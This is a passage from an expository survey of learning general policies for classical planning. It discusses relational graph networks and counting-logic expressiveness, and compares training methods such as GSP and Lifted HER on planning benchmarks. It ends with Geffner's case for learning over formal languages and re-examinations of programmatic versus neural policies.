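Adding atoms by hand requires someone to know which ones are missing. A more general solution is for the network to keep vectors for groups of nodes instead of single nodes. Colouring can also work on groups, and *The Logical Expressiveness of Topological Neural Networks* (2026) restates the classical result that colouring groups of k nodes corresponds to counting logic with k + 1 variables. Pairs are therefore enough for three-variable counting logic, C3.

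To update the pair ⟨u, v⟩, the procedure has to consider ⟨u, w⟩ and ⟨w, v⟩ together for each third node w. If it collects the two kinds of pairs separately, it loses the link through w and is no stronger than C2. A network could instead keep a vector for every triple of objects, but 50 objects would require 125,000 vectors.

Ståhlberg, Bonet and Geffner (2024), in *Learning More Expressive General Policies for Classical Planning Domains*, apply this idea by changing only the input of the relational network. Each object in their network, R-GNN[t], is a pair of original objects, so an atom on(A, B) becomes an atom over the four pairs ⟨A, A⟩, ⟨A, B⟩, ⟨B, A⟩ and ⟨B, B⟩. The readout sums only the vectors of pairs such as ⟨A, A⟩, which stand for single objects.

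The number t controls which *triangle atoms* the input also contains. A triangle atom Δ(⟨o, o′⟩, ⟨o′, o″⟩, ⟨o, o″⟩) lets the first two pairs, which share the object o′, send messages to the third. In Grid, for instance, a key opens a lock if both have the same shape. One atom relates the key to its shape, and another relates the lock to the same shape. A triangle atom combines the two, so the vector of ⟨key, lock⟩ can record that the key and lock match.

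With t = 0, there are no triangle atoms. With t = 1, the input has a triangle atom wherever the objects in each of its first two pairs occur together in some atom. Higher values of t allow longer chains. The researchers prove that the network can compute any finite collection of relations built by combining and chaining binary relations with three variables, given a suitable t, vector length and number of layers. The proof does not cover training, and the distance limit remains.

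They trained this network and several alternatives on exact distances from small instances. One alternative, R-GNN₂, uses every possible triangle atom. Another, the *Edge Transformer*, uses attention over pairs of objects and in theory has the full power of C3. The table gives coverage in per cent.

| Domain | Original network | R-GNN[0] | R-GNN[1] | R-GNN₂ | Edge Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
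| Logistics | 50 | 45 | 100 | 75 | 0 |
| Visitall-xy | 25 | 75 | 100 | 95 | 15 |
| Grid | 45 | 60 | 75 | 50 | 5 |
| Rovers | 45 | 70 | 70 | 55 | – |
| Vacuum | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | – |
| Visitall | 82 | 95 | 100 | 91 | 82 |
| Gripper | 100 | 100 | 61 | 100 | 22 |

The clearest gains are in Logistics and Visitall-xy. In Logistics, training used 2 to 5 cities and testing used 15 to 19. Finding the city of a package inside a truck takes two compositions, yet t = 1 was enough, and larger values did not improve results in any domain.

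Visitall-xy is the same task as Visitall, but the input describes each cell by two coordinates instead of treating it as an object. To compute a distance, the cell (x, y) has to exchange information with its neighbour (x′, y), which involves the three objects x, x′ and y. The original network has no atom that connects all three. Changing only the choice of objects can therefore move a task beyond C2.

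One of the improvements doesn't show up in coverage. In Vacuum, where robots with different maps have to reach a dirty spot, all the relational networks solved all 20 instances. But the original network needed 4,317 steps in total because it wandered until it happened to reach the goal, while R-GNN[1] needed 192.

### What the logical analysis predicts

Ståhlberg and colleagues expected the pair-based networks to keep their performance where C2 is enough and to improve coverage or plan quality where it is not. The results mostly agree. In Logistics, the change of architecture doubled coverage to 100 per cent with the same training objective. The researchers found this change by asking which relation the network was missing. Choosing an architecture only because it was more powerful could have led them to the Edge Transformer, which solved none of the Logistics instances. They suspect that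 its attention mechanism produces values of a different size when there are more objects than in training.

Gripper is the main exception. C2 is sufficient there, yet R-GNN[1] solved only 11 of 18 instances, while the original network solved all 18. The researchers attribute this to the large number of messages, which slows down training. But R-GNN₂, which has even more triangle atoms, also solved all 18, although it used shorter vectors, so the number of messages is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Logical analysis can show that a network lacks a relation it needs, but it does not predict whether training will succeed once that relation is available.

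Representing pairs of objects also takes a lot of memory and computation in large instances. The largest Blocksworld test has 488 blocks, which would require 238,144 vectors, one for each ordered pair. *Efficient Lookahead Encoding and Abstracted Width for Learning General Policies* instead keeps vectors for single objects and uses a short search to generate candidate states several actions ahead. Because the search handles the steps in between, the network no longer needs some of the distinctions that C2 cannot express. This method reached full coverage in Logistics and Grid on the paper's own test sets.

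## One architecture under different training methods

Researchers have trained the relational graph network in several ways on the same domains, which allows a direct test of whether a network that suits planning problems generalises well under any reasonable training method. Aichmüller and colleagues compared three training methods on the 2023 planning competition benchmark, and their coverage in Blocksworld ranged from 31 to 100 per cent.

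### Training on the results of a search

An ordinary reinforcement learning agent can only move from its current state to the next one, so a single bad action can undo all its progress. Best-first search keeps a list of options, can return to any of them, and always continues from the one that looks best. In a task with two actions per state, where the wrong one leads back to the start, an agent acting at random takes 2,046 actions on average to reach a goal 10 steps away. A search that tries each combination of state and action once needs at most 20.

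The search has to return to stored states and compute what any action would do there. This is easy in planning, where the action schemas are known, but not for a robot that can only act in the real world.

*Generalized Search for Planning* (GSP), the method of Aichmüller and colleagues, uses a best-first search called weighted A\*. Each entry in its list is a pair of a state s and an action a available there, with the score

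f(s, a) = g(s) + w · Q(s, a).

Every action gives a reward of −1. The term g(s) is minus the number of actions taken to reach s, and the network's output Q(s, a) is minus the estimated number of actions still needed, including a. The weight w is 2. The search always tries the pair with the highest score.

Suppose one pair is 3 actions from the start and has Q = −5, and another is 6 actions from the start and has Q = −3. Their scores are −3 − 10 = −13 and −6 − 6 = −12, so the search continues from the second pair, which seems closer to the goal, even though its estimated total is 9 actions and the first pair's is 8. With w = 1, the search would have chosen the first pair. With the higher weight, it gives up some plan quality to reach a goal sooner.

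What happens next depends on the state that the action produces:

- If the state is new and has available actions, the search adds them all to its list.
- If the state has no available actions, it is a dead end, and the program stores the pair with a fixed penalty.
- If the state is a goal, the program follows the path back to the start and records, for each pair on it, how many actions remained.

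The search stops when it reaches a goal or after 60 seconds. The pairs it tried go into a *replay buffer*, a store of recent experience from which training draws its examples. Five processes search while another trains the network, and each new search uses the improved values.

### Computing one update

For an ordinary pair that leads to state s′, the network's output should move towards

ŷ = −1 + max Q(s′, a′),

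where the maximum is over the actions available in s′. For a pair on a solution path, the program also knows the return R that the search achieved from there. The best possible return cannot be lower than R, so the target becomes y = max{R, ŷ}. For a dead end, the target is the fixed penalty.

For example, suppose the search found a solution that takes four actions from s, starting with a, so R = −4. The network currently outputs Q(s, a) = −8, and its best value in the next state is −6. The ordinary target would be −1 − 6 = −7, but four actions are enough, so y = max{−4, −7} = −4. The squared error is (−8 + 4)² = 16, and gradient descent raises Q(s, a) towards −4.

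If the best value in the next state were −2, the target would be −3, because a shorter solution might exist. The bound therefore corrects only estimates that are too pessimistic.

The program also chooses which instance to search next. It most often picks instances that it can solve only after trying some pairs that are not on the solution path. It picks instances that it solves without trying any such pairs less often, because it has little left to learn from them. It picks unsolved instances least often, because their searches have not yet found a goal.

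### Results on the 2023 competition

Each of the ten domains had 70 training, 30 validation and 90 test instances. The table gives coverage on the test instances in per cent. "Greedy" means the program always takes the highest-valued action, without searching. Lifted HER learns from failed attempts. LAMA is a classical planner that learns nothing and searches for a solution to each instance separately.

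| Domain | GSP, greedy | GSP, with search | Lifted HER | AlphaZero-style | LAMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 100 | 79 | 98 | 31 | 61 |
| Miconic | 100 | 98 | 90 | 28 | 100 |
| Spanner | 100 | 27 | 97 | 73 | 33 |
| Ferry | 87 | 77 | 100 | 19 | 78 |
| Transport | 73 | 57 | 96 | 0 | 77 |
| Satellite | 61 | 33 | 56 | 0 | 100 |
| Childsnack | 41 | 29 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Rovers | 24 | 11 | 32 | 0 | 79 |
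| Floortile | 20 | 28 | 0 | 0 | 13 |
| Sokoban | 14 | 32 | 8 | 0 | 44 |

GSP trained on at most 29 blocks and solved every Blocksworld test instance, including the one with 488 blocks, without search. It also solved every instance of Miconic and Spanner.

The AlphaZero-style method used the same relational network. AlphaZero uses Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many continuations from the current position before choosing a move. This version trained the network to predict which actions the search had tried most often and what return followed. Its average coverage over the ten domains was 15 per cent, compared with 62 per cent for greedy GSP. Many runs failed on some validation instances, so the problem appeared before testing on the large instances.

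Aichmüller and colleagues do not rule out that AlphaZero could do better with more simulations, a faster implementation and recent improvements to the algorithm. The comparison therefore shows that this network can fail badly under a plausible training method, but it does not show that tree search is unsuitable in general.

Lifted HER also averaged 62 per cent, although it trains without best-first search. Good generalisation therefore doesn't depend on GSP's method, and the best method varies by domain.

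The results also vary between runs of the same method. The table reports the GSP run with the best validation score. Over five runs, mean coverage in Blocksworld was 83 per cent, with a standard deviation of 24 points. In Transport the mean was 85 per cent, which is higher than the selected run's coverage.

When GSP was trained without the bounds from solved searches, mean coverage fell from 97 to 36 per cent in Spanner and from 96 to 74 per cent in Miconic. But removing the dead-end penalty raised coverage in Childsnack from 33 to 53 per cent, so the same training rule can help in one domain and hurt in another.

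Searching at test time usually lowered coverage, for two reasons. Large instances have so many available actions that the search runs out of its budget of 10,000 steps or one hour. The network also ranks actions within one state better than it compares state-action pairs from different states. It receives all of a state's actions together, so it can compare them directly, but nothing similar keeps its values consistent across states. Weighted A\* has to compare pairs from across the whole search, whereas greedy execution needs only the ranking within a state.

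### Relabelling failed attempts

*Hindsight experience replay* (HER) deals with rare rewards in another way. When an attempt fails, the program replaces the original goal with one the attempt did achieve, then trains on the attempt as a success. *First-Order Representation Languages for Goal-Conditioned RL* (Ståhlberg and Geffner, 2025) compares three ways of choosing the new goal, using the same relational network and learning algorithm for each.

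Suppose the goal is a tower with b1 on b2, b2 on b3 and b3 on b4, and an attempt ends with b7 on b5 and b5 on b2.

- *State HER* makes the entire final state the new goal, including the positions of blocks that don't matter.
- *Propositional HER* keeps the largest part of the original goal that is true. Here no part is true, so it learns nothing from the attempt.
- *Lifted HER* replaces the blocks with variables. Part of the original goal has the form on(X, Y) and on(Y, Z), and the attempt achieved this form with other blocks. The new goal is on(b7, b5) and on(b5, b2).

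As the policy improves, its attempts achieve larger parts of the goal, so the training goals become harder without a hand-designed curriculum. Over 15 test sets, state HER solved 51.0 per cent of instances, lifted HER 78.6 per cent and propositional HER 82.4 per cent. Lifted HER did better when the goal was a single atom. In a maze whose goal was about 65 steps away, propositional HER produced no successful attempts in 120 hours, while lifted HER reached 100 per cent coverage.

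Relabelling works best when a goal splits into parts that an agent can achieve separately, as in Ferry and Transport, where each car or package has its own destination. An attempt that moves three packages to the wrong places still shows how to move three packages. This probably explains why Lifted HER did so well in these domains, although its lead also depends on the test conditions. *Efficient Lookahead Encoding and Abstracted Width for Learning General Policies* reports only 69 per cent in Ferry and 82 per cent in Transport for newly trained Lifted HER policies with a limit of 1,000 actions. Some Ferry instances have example solutions of more than 3,000 steps.

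In Delivery, an agent may deliver one package by chance early in training but almost never brings two to the same cell, so it learns to deliver one and stops improving. Lifted HER solved 12 per cent of the Delivery instances and greedy GSP solved 93 per cent. For this comparison, Aichmüller and colleagues used some additional test instances to choose between saved versions of the GSP network, which may have inflated GSP's score.

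Dead ends cause a different problem. Ståhlberg and Geffner point out that an attempt in Childsnack may feed some children and then run out of gluten-free ingredients. Relabelling turns this into a success at feeding those children, so the network never learns to save the ingredients.

The same problem probably occurs in Sokoban. Pushing a box into a corner makes the puzzle unsolvable if the box belongs elsewhere, but relabelling counts that push as a success at putting a box in the corner. On a separate set of 1,000 Sokoban puzzles of fixed size, Lifted HER solved 309 and greedy GSP solved 681. With search, GSP solved all 1,000.

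### Changing only the learning target

Training methods such as GSP and Lifted HER differ in several respects. In *Per-Domain Generalizing Policies*, Müller, Oster and colleagues (2026) trained the relational network on shortest plans from a classical planner and varied only the learning target.

One version learned the number of remaining steps from each state. Another learned the number of steps after each action, but the plans provide this number only for the action the planner chose. The network predicted these numbers well, with an average error of 0.54, but gave nearly the same values to the actions the planner had not chosen. Its policy therefore often picked actions almost at random.

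The remedy was to penalise low values for the other actions. If five steps remain, the chosen action should have a value of 5, and the penalty pushes every other action to at least 6. These higher values are not always correct, because another action may be just as good, but they make the policy follow the planner's choice.

In a test on Blocksworld instances of increasing size, the network without the penalty stopped at 5 blocks, where its coverage fell below 30 per cent. With the penalty, it reached 54 blocks. Both versions used the same architecture and plans.

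On the competition's test sets for seven domains, the version that used state values solved 27 per cent of instances on average. The best version with a penalty solved 60 per cent, and coverage in Transport rose from 24 to 74 per cent. The policies had only one minute per instance, which favours action values because they are faster to compute. But action values with the penalty also did better in the test on instances of increasing size, which had no time limit.

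### Which failures come from the network

The Rovers and Satellite domains require relations that two-variable counting logic (C2) cannot express. Aichmüller and colleagues attribute the learned policies' poor results in these domains to this limit, which does not affect LAMA.

*Efficient Lookahead Encoding and Abstracted Width for Learning General Policies* supports this explanation. It kept the architecture but changed how the input describes possible next states, and it let the policy choose among states several actions ahead. Together, these changes raised coverage from 57 to 98 per cent in Satellite and from 30 to 74 per cent in Rovers. The new input alone raised coverage to only 61 and 48 per cent, respectively. Much of the gain therefore came from looking further ahead.

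But the logical limit does not explain the whole failure. Müller and colleagues raised coverage from 32 to 67 per cent in Satellite and from 24 to 38 per cent in Rovers by changing the learning target, without looking further ahead. The earlier policies had therefore not used everything the network could express.

In Floortile, robots paint floor tiles and cannot walk over the painted ones, so an early mistake can make the instance unsolvable. GSP did not solve even all the training instances. Lifted HER solved none of the test instances, because failed attempts rarely contain useful examples of the precise sequences required. Looking several actions ahead still left coverage at zero. The network of Müller and colleagues also solved none when trained to estimate state values, but it solved 38 per cent when trained to estimate action values with a penalty. At least part of the failure in Floortile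 therefore comes from training.

GSP's search clearly failed on the 24-puzzle, in which numbered tiles slide on a five-by-five board. GSP never found a solution during training, so it had no successes to learn from. Two earlier methods solved all 1,000 test puzzles. They increased the search budget after failures, and their smaller networks, built for a fixed board size, were faster to run. These results do not show whether the relational network could represent a good strategy for the puzzle.

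Another difficulty in Childsnack is that listing the available actions takes up to ten minutes in the largest instances, so any method that scores every action is slow, however accurate its values are.

### PushWorld

Kansky, Vaidyanath and colleagues (2023) tested DQN and PPO on *PushWorld*, a set of puzzles in which an agent pushes objects of various shapes into place, sometimes using one object as a tool to move another. On the most varied set of small, computer-generated puzzles, DQN solved 10.1 per cent of the test puzzles and PPO 5.7 per cent. Greedy GSP solved 93 of 200, and GSP with search solved all 200.

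This comparison does not isolate the effect of the training method. DQN and PPO used convolutional networks that received the grid as an image, while GSP received objects and relations and was given the effects of every action. The rewards also differed, since DQN and PPO received one for each object moved into place. PPO solved only 21.2 per cent of its training puzzles, so its failures were not only failures to generalise.

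The next level has 68 hand-designed puzzles that people typically solve within seconds. GSP had trained only on the easier level. It solved 5 of the 63 puzzles it could take as input without search, and 48 with search. DQN and PPO trained on this level and were tested on the same puzzles, but solved less than 1 per cent and 6 per cent. LAMA solved 60 puzzles without training.

### Predicting states or actions

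A network can also learn to predict the next state on the way to the goal, instead of which action to take. Gupta, Pallagani and colleagues (2026) tested this with small models in *On Sample-Efficient Generalized Planning via Learned Transition Models*. They represented each state as a list of how many nodes in its graph had each colour after two rounds of Weisfeiler–Leman colouring, so the list's length did not depend on the number of objects. The model predicted the next state's list, and a program used the action schemas to compute every possible next state and chose the one whose list was closest to the prediction.

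The table compares the best of these models with the best transformer that predicted actions, on instances larger than any in training. Coverage is in per cent.

| Domain | Training sizes | Test sizes | Predicting states | Predicting actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 4–7 blocks | 9–17 blocks | 50 | 13 |
| Visitall | 1–16 cells | 24–121 cells | 100 | 64 |
| Gripper | 2–8 balls | 12–42 balls | 42 | 79 |
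| Logistics | 1–5 goals | 7–15 goals | 0 | 0 |

Gupta and colleagues conclude that learning how states change is a stronger inductive bias than a larger architecture. The table is weak evidence for this, because the models also differed in architecture and input format, and the result in Gripper was the opposite. The action schemas also prevented the state-predicting models from choosing impossible actions. That was probably not these models' only advantage, since PlanGPT, another transformer in the study, solved none of the larger instances even when it could choose only available actions.

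Two cleaner comparisons within the study used the same kind of model, a collection of decision trees. When the trees predicted only the change from one state to the next instead of the whole next state, coverage rose from 25 to 50 per cent in Blocksworld and from 15 to 100 per cent in Visitall. When the input had a fixed position for each object instead of colour counts, the trees that predicted changes solved none of the larger Blocksworld instances and 16 per cent of the larger Visitall instances. The input had enough positions for the largest test instances, but training never used the extra ones.

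Neither prediction target helped in Logistics. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to the long chains of dependencies between trucks, planes and packages, which a prediction one step ahead may miss. The colour counts also have the same C2 limit that held back the standard relational network in this domain, and a different prediction target cannot restore information that the input has lost.

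## The argument for learning over a formal language

Ståhlberg and colleagues used logic to work out which relation their network could not compute, then repaired the Logistics policies. Geffner proposes that researchers start by choosing a formal language suited to what the agent has to learn, then have a program learn representations in that language, with or without neural networks.

### Syntax, semantics and target languages

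A formal language has a *syntax*, which determines which strings of symbols are expressions, and a *semantics*, which determines what each expression means. A *target language* is a formal language in which a learner has to express its result. For example, Geffner writes a Blocksworld policy for clearing a block x as two rules:

{¬H, n > 0} ↦ {H, n↓}

{H, n > 0} ↦ {¬H}

H is true when the agent holds a block, and n is the number of blocks above x. The syntax puts conditions on the left and changes on the right. Under the semantics, a rule permits a step if its conditions hold before the step, the features on the right change as specified, and all other features keep their values. The first rule therefore permits picking up the top block of the pile above x, and the second permits putting it down anywhere except back on that pile.

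The same two rules are well defined for instances of any size. If x is at the bottom of a tower of 500 blocks, n starts at 499, and the policy reaches the goal after 499 pick-ups and 498 put-downs.

Yoshua Bengio also considers language important for generalisation, but Geffner points out that Bengio means natural language. English has no exact rules that determine whether "the package is near the door" is true in a given state.

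A vocabulary made for one task can have exact semantics and still be too narrow for others. Karel, a small programming language for a simulated robot, has built-in expressions such as frontIsClear, which are no use in Blocksworld. PDDL defines what predicates and action schemas are, and each domain supplies its own, including any for walls or packages.

Background knowledge consists of facts or rules that people write in the language before learning starts, such as a definition of "above" in terms of "on". Inductive logic programming, which learns logical rules from examples, generally relies on such knowledge, but Geffner wants learners to do without it.

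### McCarthy on discovering abstractions

The idea goes back to John McCarthy (1960), whose *Programs with Common Sense* proposed the advice taker, a program that would reason with sentences of logic. He argued that to discover an abstraction, a machine most likely has to be able to "represent this abstraction in some relatively simple way". Arthur Samuel's draughts program could adjust the weights of factors that Samuel had chosen, but McCarthy thought that no existing or proposed method could discover a general principle of the game.

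A machine could in theory learn any behaviour by trying arbitrary neural networks, Turing machines or computer programs. McCarthy thought this would be difficult because interesting behaviours are extremely rare among all the possibilities, and because a small change at a high level of abstraction has no simple counterpart in these representations. In Delivery, for instance, replacing "nearest package" with "farthest package" changes one word of the rule but might change many of a network's weights.

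In *Generality in Artificial Intelligence* (1987), McCarthy cites an early experiment in which Friedberg tried to improve programs by random modification. The method learned only to move a single bit from one memory cell to another. McCarthy preferred to store knowledge as statements of fact because they have many uses. A program that stores the fact that colliding objects make a noise can use it to make a noise, avoid making one, or infer from silence that two cars did not collide.

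McCarthy also describes the *frame problem*. In his early logic of actions, one axiom stated that painting a block changes its colour, and another had to state that painting does not move it. Every new property required more such axioms. STRIPS avoids this because, by default, its semantics leave any atom that an action does not list unchanged. The move schema in Delivery therefore needs no extra clause when a fifth package is added. He found STRIPS much more specialised than the logic it replaced, but this default is a clear case of semantics producing generalisation.

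### Pearl's causal models

Judea Pearl made a similar argument about cause and effect. A *structural causal model* consists of variables and equations that determine how each variable depends on its direct causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) gives the example of a gas grill:

- gas level = gas connected × knob
- flame = gas level × igniter
- cooking = flame × meat on

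The knob, gas level, flame and cooking variables take values from 0 to 3, and the other variables are 0 or 1. With the gas connected, the knob at 3, the igniter pressed and the meat on, all three equations give 3, and the meat is well done.

If someone now intervenes and sets the flame to 1 by other means, we compute the result by replacing the second equation with flame = 1 and leaving the others alone. Cooking becomes 1 × 1 = 1, so the meat is rare, while the gas level stays at 3. If we had instead only observed a flame of 1 with the igniter pressed, we would have concluded that the gas level was 1.

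*Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (Pearl, 2018) distinguishes three levels of question, each with its own kind of formula. P(y | x) is the probability of y after seeing x, and P(y | do(x)) is its probability after making x happen. An intervention that sets flame to 1 is written do(flame = 1). The third level concerns what would have happened if x had been different. Pearl argues that no number of observations alone can answer questions about interventions.

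Mlodozeniec, Krueger and Turner (2025), in *Probabilistic Modelling is Sufficient for Causal Inference*, reply that causality does not need a special notation. They write one ordinary probability model that covers both the observed world and the world after an intervention, and state which parts the two worlds share. On their account, do-notation is a useful shorthand for this.

They agree with Pearl that reading effects directly off the data can be badly misleading. In one of their numerical examples, people with worse headaches take more aspirin. People who take twice the dose have headaches about one and a half times as long, although assigning someone twice the dose would halve the headache. For Geffner's purposes, the particular notation may therefore matter less than stating exactly what an action changes and what it leaves alone.

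Planning languages can express such statements too. Geffner notes that causal models compactly describe how interventions change probability distributions, while action schemas describe how interventions change states. He takes from Pearl the idea that researchers should know the form of what they are looking for. Pearl (2021), in *Radical Empiricism and Machine Learning Research*, compares the search for causal models to looking for a needle in a haystack, which is probably hopeless for someone who has never seen a needle. Geffner's argument does not depend on Pearl's claim about the limits of observation, which does not directly apply to reinforcement learning because an agent that acts is already intervening.

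### Five premises

Geffner's case for target languages rests on five premises:

1. A solution to an unbounded family of problems must be finite and refer only to what all the instances share.
2. A first-order language, which can refer to objects and relations through variables, can express such solutions, and its semantics fixes what they mean in unseen instances.
3. A preference for short descriptions is an explicit and measurable bias.
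4. Programs can learn such descriptions without people writing them.
5. Knowing what a program should learn makes its failures easier to diagnose.

The first premise is hard to deny, because Delivery has infinitely many instances and no agent can store a separate answer for each. But the premise does not favour formal languages over the relational graph network, which also has a finite number of weights and depends only on the predicates. It also does not guarantee that there is a policy that decides quickly. Sokoban probably has no such policy, and the finite description that carries over to new Sokoban puzzles may instead be the action model, which a planner can use to search.

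### A known meaning and a true rule

The second premise does not guarantee that a formula with a clear meaning is correct. A learner could express min(x, 4), the faulty estimate from the tower example, in logic as "4 if at least four blocks rest on another block, and otherwise the number that do". This formula has a clear meaning in a tower of 500 blocks, but it gives 4 instead of 499.

The semantics provides a way to find such errors by reasoning instead of testing. *Learning general policies and sketches* (Geffner, 2023) reports learned policies for nine classes of planning problems and states that each can be proved correct.

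A trained network also has an exact semantics, since its weights and the rules of arithmetic determine its output in every state. However, the effect of a single weight depends on many other weights, while the expression n↓ means the same in every policy that contains it.

McCarthy raised a more basic difficulty. Someone who writes down that birds can fly has to make exceptions for penguins and dead birds, and a critic can always add another, such as a bird with its feet in concrete. He concluded that there is no most general context in which a statement holds. Classical planning avoids the problem by defining its action schemas as complete. In a real warehouse, the drop action would fail if the shelf were full, so the drop schema would be false even though the semantics would still determine exactly what it implies.

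### Description length as a bias

To measure the length of a policy, Geffner gives each feature a complexity score, the number of grammar rules needed to build it from the domain's predicates. The learner looks for the set of features with the lowest total score that supports a policy for all the training instances. For Delivery, the program in his 2023 talk selected four features with a total score of 30 from a pool of 1,373. The scores rank all of the roughly 147 billion possible sets of four before training starts.

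The penalty on non-zero weights that Nerem and colleagues used is also an explicit measure of size, so Geffner's claim that deep learning has no similar notion is too strong.

A harder problem is that description length depends on the language. If a language can count any set of blocks, x takes one expression, "the number of blocks that rest on another", and min(x, 4) takes the same expression plus a cap. Now suppose the language can only test whether at least one block rests on another, at least two, and so on. Adding up the first four tests, with 1 for true and 0 for false, gives min(x, 4). But x would need one test for every possible number of blocks, so it has no finite expression. In this second language, a preference for short descriptions selects min(x, 4), which is the wrong function.

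The shortest descriptions of a policy in two general-purpose programming languages differ in length by at most a fixed amount, the length of a program that translates one language into the other. This bound is little help in practice, because the translator may be much longer than any policy under consideration, and a restricted language may be unable to express a translation at all.

This dependence on the language was already part of McCarthy's argument, since he complained that simple ideas take long descriptions in neural networks. A preference for short descriptions therefore works only as well as the language they are written in. Someone had to decide to include counts of objects in Geffner's grammar, along with the special kind of feature that Delivery needs for the distance between objects.

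The best defence is to use one grammar for many domains. If it yields short, correct policies in all nine problem classes, its designers cannot have tailored it to only one of them. But these are familiar planning benchmarks, so domains invented after the grammar was fixed would be a stronger test.

### Human knowledge in the language

Pearl and Geffner disagree about where the descriptions should come from. Pearl wants learning to combine data with man-made models. He cites the COVID-19 pandemic, when data were sparse and unreliable and people had to act quickly using existing models of how epidemics spread. Geffner wants programs to learn the models. Programs have already recovered predicates and action schemas from the graph of a domain's states. In 2023 he listed doing this by gradient descent as an open problem, and *Differentiable Learning of Lifted Action Schemas for Classical Planning*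 (2026) addresses a closely related problem.

Even so, people choose the language, and that choice contains knowledge. Using action schemas means assuming that the world consists of objects, that a few relations describe it, and that each action changes only a few atoms. Geffner can answer that people supply this knowledge once, not separately for each domain. But the same is true of a convolution or a graph network, so this answer does not distinguish languages from architectures. It also does not explain how an agent would find objects and predicates in a camera image, which Geffner regards as a solvable technical problem.

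A target language is therefore an inductive bias. Pearl and Bengio argued by email about a version of this point. One view is that causal reasoning is a special kind of inductive bias within machine learning, while Pearl sees machine learning as a supplement to causal inference.

Geffner accepts that languages create biases and sees this as an advantage. He proposes, despite the "vs." in his title, that researchers state the bias in a form that does not depend on the learning method. A network trained by gradient descent and a program that searches for rules could then target the same kind of policy, and others could check whether either had found one.

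### Diagnosing failures

The Logistics repair is good evidence for the fifth premise. Geffner goes further in his 2023 talk, where he attributes the failures in Logistics, Grid and Spanner to limited expressiveness and to the conflict between general and shortest solutions. He says the reinforcement learning algorithm had nothing to do with these failures, and that addressing the two problems gave 100 per cent coverage in every domain.

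The published experiments support only part of this. The researchers did not test their remedies in Grid, and the failures in Spanner did come from the training procedure.

The successful diagnosis also did not require learning in a formal language. Ståhlberg and colleagues used logic to analyse a neural network and then continued to train a neural network. This supports a weaker version of Geffner's proposal, which he also endorses, where the language specifies *what* to learn and deep learning is one way to learn it.

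### Racing cars, robots and parking

Several studies from 2018 to 2021 reported that policies written as short programs generalised better than neural networks, which seemed to be more direct evidence for learning over a formal language. Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, re-examined three of their benchmarks and found that much of the difference came from how the networks had been trained.

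The first benchmark is TORCS, a car-racing simulator. The programs switch between simple controllers that read the car's sensors. In the original study, networks drove faster than the programs on the training tracks but crashed on every new track. Rajabpour and colleagues suspected that the programs succeeded because they drove more slowly. The networks' reward at each moment was

β · v · cos θ − |v · sin θ| − v · |d|,

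where v is the speed, θ is the angle between the car and the track, and d is the distance from the centre line. They lowered β from 1 to 0.5. For a car parallel to the track, the reward is v · (β − |d|), so extra speed now pays only when d is below 0.5 instead of below 1.

The table gives average lap times in minutes and seconds. The last column gives the number of cautious networks that completed the track. Only networks that had learned the training track went on to the new tracks.

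| Track | Programs | Networks, original reward | Networks, cautious reward | Cautious networks that finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G-Track-1 (training) | 1:01 | 0:54 | 1:17 | 13 of 30 |
| G-Track-2 | 1:40 | crashed | 1:48 | 10 of 13 |
| E-Road | 1:51 | crashed | 1:54 | 9 of 13 |
| Aalborg (training) | 2:38 | 1:49 | 2:24 | 4 of 15 |
| Alpine-2 | 3:16 | crashed | 3:13 | 4 of 4 |
| Ruudskogen | 3:19 | crashed | 2:46 | 4 of 4 |

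Networks can therefore generalise on this benchmark, but most training runs did not reach the generalisation test. Only a third of the 30 networks trained on G-Track-1 completed G-Track-2, whereas all three programs did.

Speed also does not fully explain which controllers generalised. On G-Track-1, the cautious networks were slower than the programs, yet some of them failed on the new tracks. On Aalborg, they were faster than the programs, and all four that learned the track generalised. Rajabpour and colleagues conjecture that the programs would stop generalising if they were better optimised for speed, but they did not test this.

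The second benchmark uses Karel's robot, which moves around a grid and picks up or puts down markers. Agents trained on 8 × 8 or 12 × 12 grids and were then tested on 100 × 100 grids. The table gives the average score on the small grids, followed by the score on the large ones. A perfect score is 1.

| Policy | StairClimber | Maze | TopOff | FourCorner | Harvester |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programs | 1.00 → 1.00 | 1.00 → 1.00 | 0.81 → 0.21 | 0.45 → 0.45 | 0.45 → 0.00 |
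| PPO, whole grid | 1.00 → 0.00 | 1.00 → 0.00 | 0.32 → 0.01 | 0.29 → 0.00 | 0.90 → 0.00 |
| PPO, nearby cells, LSTM | 0.13 → 0.00 | 1.00 → 0.04 | 0.63 → 0.15 | 0.36 → 0.37 | 0.32 → 0.02 |
| PPO, nearby cells, last action | 1.00 → 1.00 | 1.00 → 1.00 | 1.00 → 1.00 | 1.00 → 1.00 | 0.59 → 0.04 |

The first three rows come from the original study. For the last row, Rajabpour and colleagues used a simple network that received only the robot's readings of nearby cells and its previous action. The previous action matters because the readings can be the same whether the robot is climbing or descending the stairs. This network scored perfectly on the large grids in four tasks, where PPO with a view of the whole grid had scored 0 or 0.01. In Harvester, every method failed on the large grids.

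The small input helps explain this. The robot has four yes-or-no readings (whether the way is clear in front, to the left and to the right, and whether a marker is present) and five possible actions. That makes 16 × 5 = 80 combinations, so the policy is in effect a table of about 80 rows, however large the grid is. In a maze, such a table can encode "follow the right-hand wall". When a network takes the whole grid as input, its inputs on the large grids are unlike any in training.

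In the third benchmark, Parking, a car has to leave a space between two other cars, and the space is tighter in testing than in training. The programs are state machines, which switch between a few fixed manoeuvres. On average, they solved 26 per cent of the training cases and 16 per cent of the test cases, while networks trained with DQN solved 86 and 18 per cent. But two of the 30 state machines solved all 100 test cases, and none of the 15 networks did. Which method generalised better depends on whether one values average performance or the chance of a fully reliable policy.

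### What the comparison leaves of the case for languages

These results remove most of the evidence that writing a policy as a program is enough to make it generalise better, though parking is a partial exception. *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning*, one of the original TORCS studies, had also found that decision trees generalised better than networks but worse than programs. That ranking could reflect differences in driving style as much as in the form of the policy.

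The vocabulary of the language may still matter a great deal. In Karel, the successful network did not use the programming language's loops or conditions, but it received the same readings that were available to programs in that language, which people had chosen for this particular robot.

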